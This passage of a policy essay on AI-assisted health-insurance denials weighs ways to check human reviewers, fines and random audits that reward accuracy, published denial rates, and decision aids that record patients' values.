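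How often reviewers overrule a tool is weak evidence of whether they check its work. A reviewer who agrees with it 98% of the time may be signing without reading, or the tool may be very good. A regulator could find out by taking requests for care that independent doctors had judged necessary, attaching a false recommendation to refuse each one, and adding them to the reviewers' queue. If reviewers refused 40 of 50 such requests, they would have caught only a fifth of the mistakes.

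New reporting rules may provide other evidence. According to the AMA, a 2025 Maryland law requires insurers to report quarterly whether they used AI or other software in adverse decisions. Researchers could compare how often appeals overturn denials made with and without software. They would need to compare similar treatments, because insurers may use software mostly for simple requests.

An executive at the insurer Elevance Health says in Healthcare Innovation's *Why Value Alignment Is Becoming Healthcare AI’s Defining Issue* that humans review denials and that the company continuously audits decisions made with AI. This is the company's own account, and it gives no error rate.

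Careful review is expensive. Cigna's doctors would have needed 100 hours to review its 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each, but 50,000 hours at ten minutes each, or about 150 doctors working full time for two months. Requiring a human to read each file could therefore make it unprofitable again to refuse small claims, including claims for useless scans.

Human review can restrain deliberate cost-cutting a little, and it can correct an error caused by a faulty proxy measure if the reviewer looks at the patient's record. It does much less to protect a patient's values, because a reviewer who asks only whether care is medically necessary has no reason to ask what the patient wants.

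### Changing what payers and reviewers earn

A more direct way to discourage wrongful denials is to fine insurers for each denial overturned on appeal. The fine would have to be large because so few patients appeal. If one denial in ten is overturned, refusing a $5,000 treatment gains an insurer $4,500 on average, and the fine would have to be $45,000, nine times the price of the treatment, to cancel that gain. If patients appealed half of all denials and won 80% of those appeals, the average gain would be $3,000 and a $7,500 fine would cancel it.

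AI may make appeals more common. KFF notes that patients and doctors already use it to write appeal letters from medical records and plan documents. But patients may get incorrect advice, and federal health-privacy law does not cover many of the companies that offer these tools. Hospitals could also use the tools to contest every denial, including the correct ones. Fines for overturned denials would then push insurers to approve useless care. The fines would also give insurers a reason to make appealing harder, since an insurer avoids paying for the treatment and the fine whenever a patient gives up.

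Random audits avoid this last problem because they include patients who never appeal. A payer could use them to reward accuracy instead of savings. Suppose it pays a reviewing company the same fee for every decision, and independent specialists recheck 2% of the decisions. The company loses $1,500 for each wrongful refusal they find and $500 for each wrongful approval. If *q* is the chance that the treatment is necessary, the company does better by refusing only when

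*q* × 1,500 < (1 − *q*) × 500, that is, *q* < 0.25.

If each recheck costs $200, auditing 2,000 of 100,000 decisions would cost $400,000, or $4 per request.

Specialists often disagree about what is necessary, and some earn their living from the procedures they would be judging. A flat fee also leaves companies with an incentive to refuse care if the payer renews contracts with whichever company saves it the most money. The evidence that paying for accuracy would work is indirect. Penalties for readmissions appear to have made hospitals treat patients more thoroughly, but English doctors who faced blood-pressure targets also rounded their readings down. A payer should therefore expect reviewing companies to respond to accuracy payments and to look for ways around them.

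Publishing denial rates would put pressure on insurers without changing what they earn. Utah's law requires insurers to publish them from 2027. Under a second law that RISE describes, Maryland's insurance commissioner has been able to investigate sharp increases in denials since June 2026. But an insurer can lower its denial rate without denying fewer requests. If it denies 10,000 of 100,000 requests, its rate is 10%. If it then requires approval for another 100,000 routine treatments and approves them all, the rate falls to 5%, although it still denies 10,000 requests and has made more work for everyone else. Publishing a separate rate for each treatment would make this change harder to hide, and auditing a sample of denials would show how many were wrong.

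Payment rules suit cases where an institution has deliberately put savings first. They could also give a company a reason to replace a faulty proxy, if audits made the resulting mistakes expensive. They have little effect on advice that overlooks a patient's values, because a reviewer can accurately judge medical necessity without knowing what the patient wants.

### Asking before recommending

Decision aids address that problem, and they have much better trial evidence than the other remedies. Dawn Stacey and colleagues reviewed 209 studies of them for the research network Cochrane in 2024. People who used an aid were about 75% more likely than people receiving usual care to make an informed choice that matched their values, based on the 21 trials that measured this outcome. Using an aid during an appointment made the appointment about a minute and a half longer.

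The trials measured the match between values and choices in different ways, so the 75% is only a rough average. Most of the aids had fixed content, which experts could check for bias before any patient saw it, whereas a chatbot writes new text for each patient. The trials support telling patients about their options and asking what matters to them, but they don't show that a language model can do this as well as a leaflet.

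Questions about patients' values also have to be specific to the decision. According to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care*, the values patients consider most relevant depend on the choice they face. When planning for future care, for example, they mention independence, dignity and the capacity to make decisions. A general questionnaire filled in when a patient joins a clinic would miss much of this. A patient who ranks independence highly may mean living at home, but the form wouldn't show whether she would accept a month in a rehabilitation unit to be able to do so.

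Basu's prompt changes did not clearly improve how the model used the patient's answers. It might be safer for a program to ask the patient how she would rate life with the side effects of treatment A, calculate the value of each option without the model, and show her and her doctor the rating at which the best option changes, which was 0.45 in the earlier example.

A decision aid can't help a patient whose insurer refuses to pay for the treatment she chooses. Adding her goals to the coverage request would at least let the reviewer consider them, for example by approving another week of rehabilitation for a woman who has to climb stairs to reach her bedroom. But an insurer could also use this record against her. A patient who once wrote that she dreaded hospitals might find that sentence quoted in a refusal, so she would need to be able to see and correct the record.
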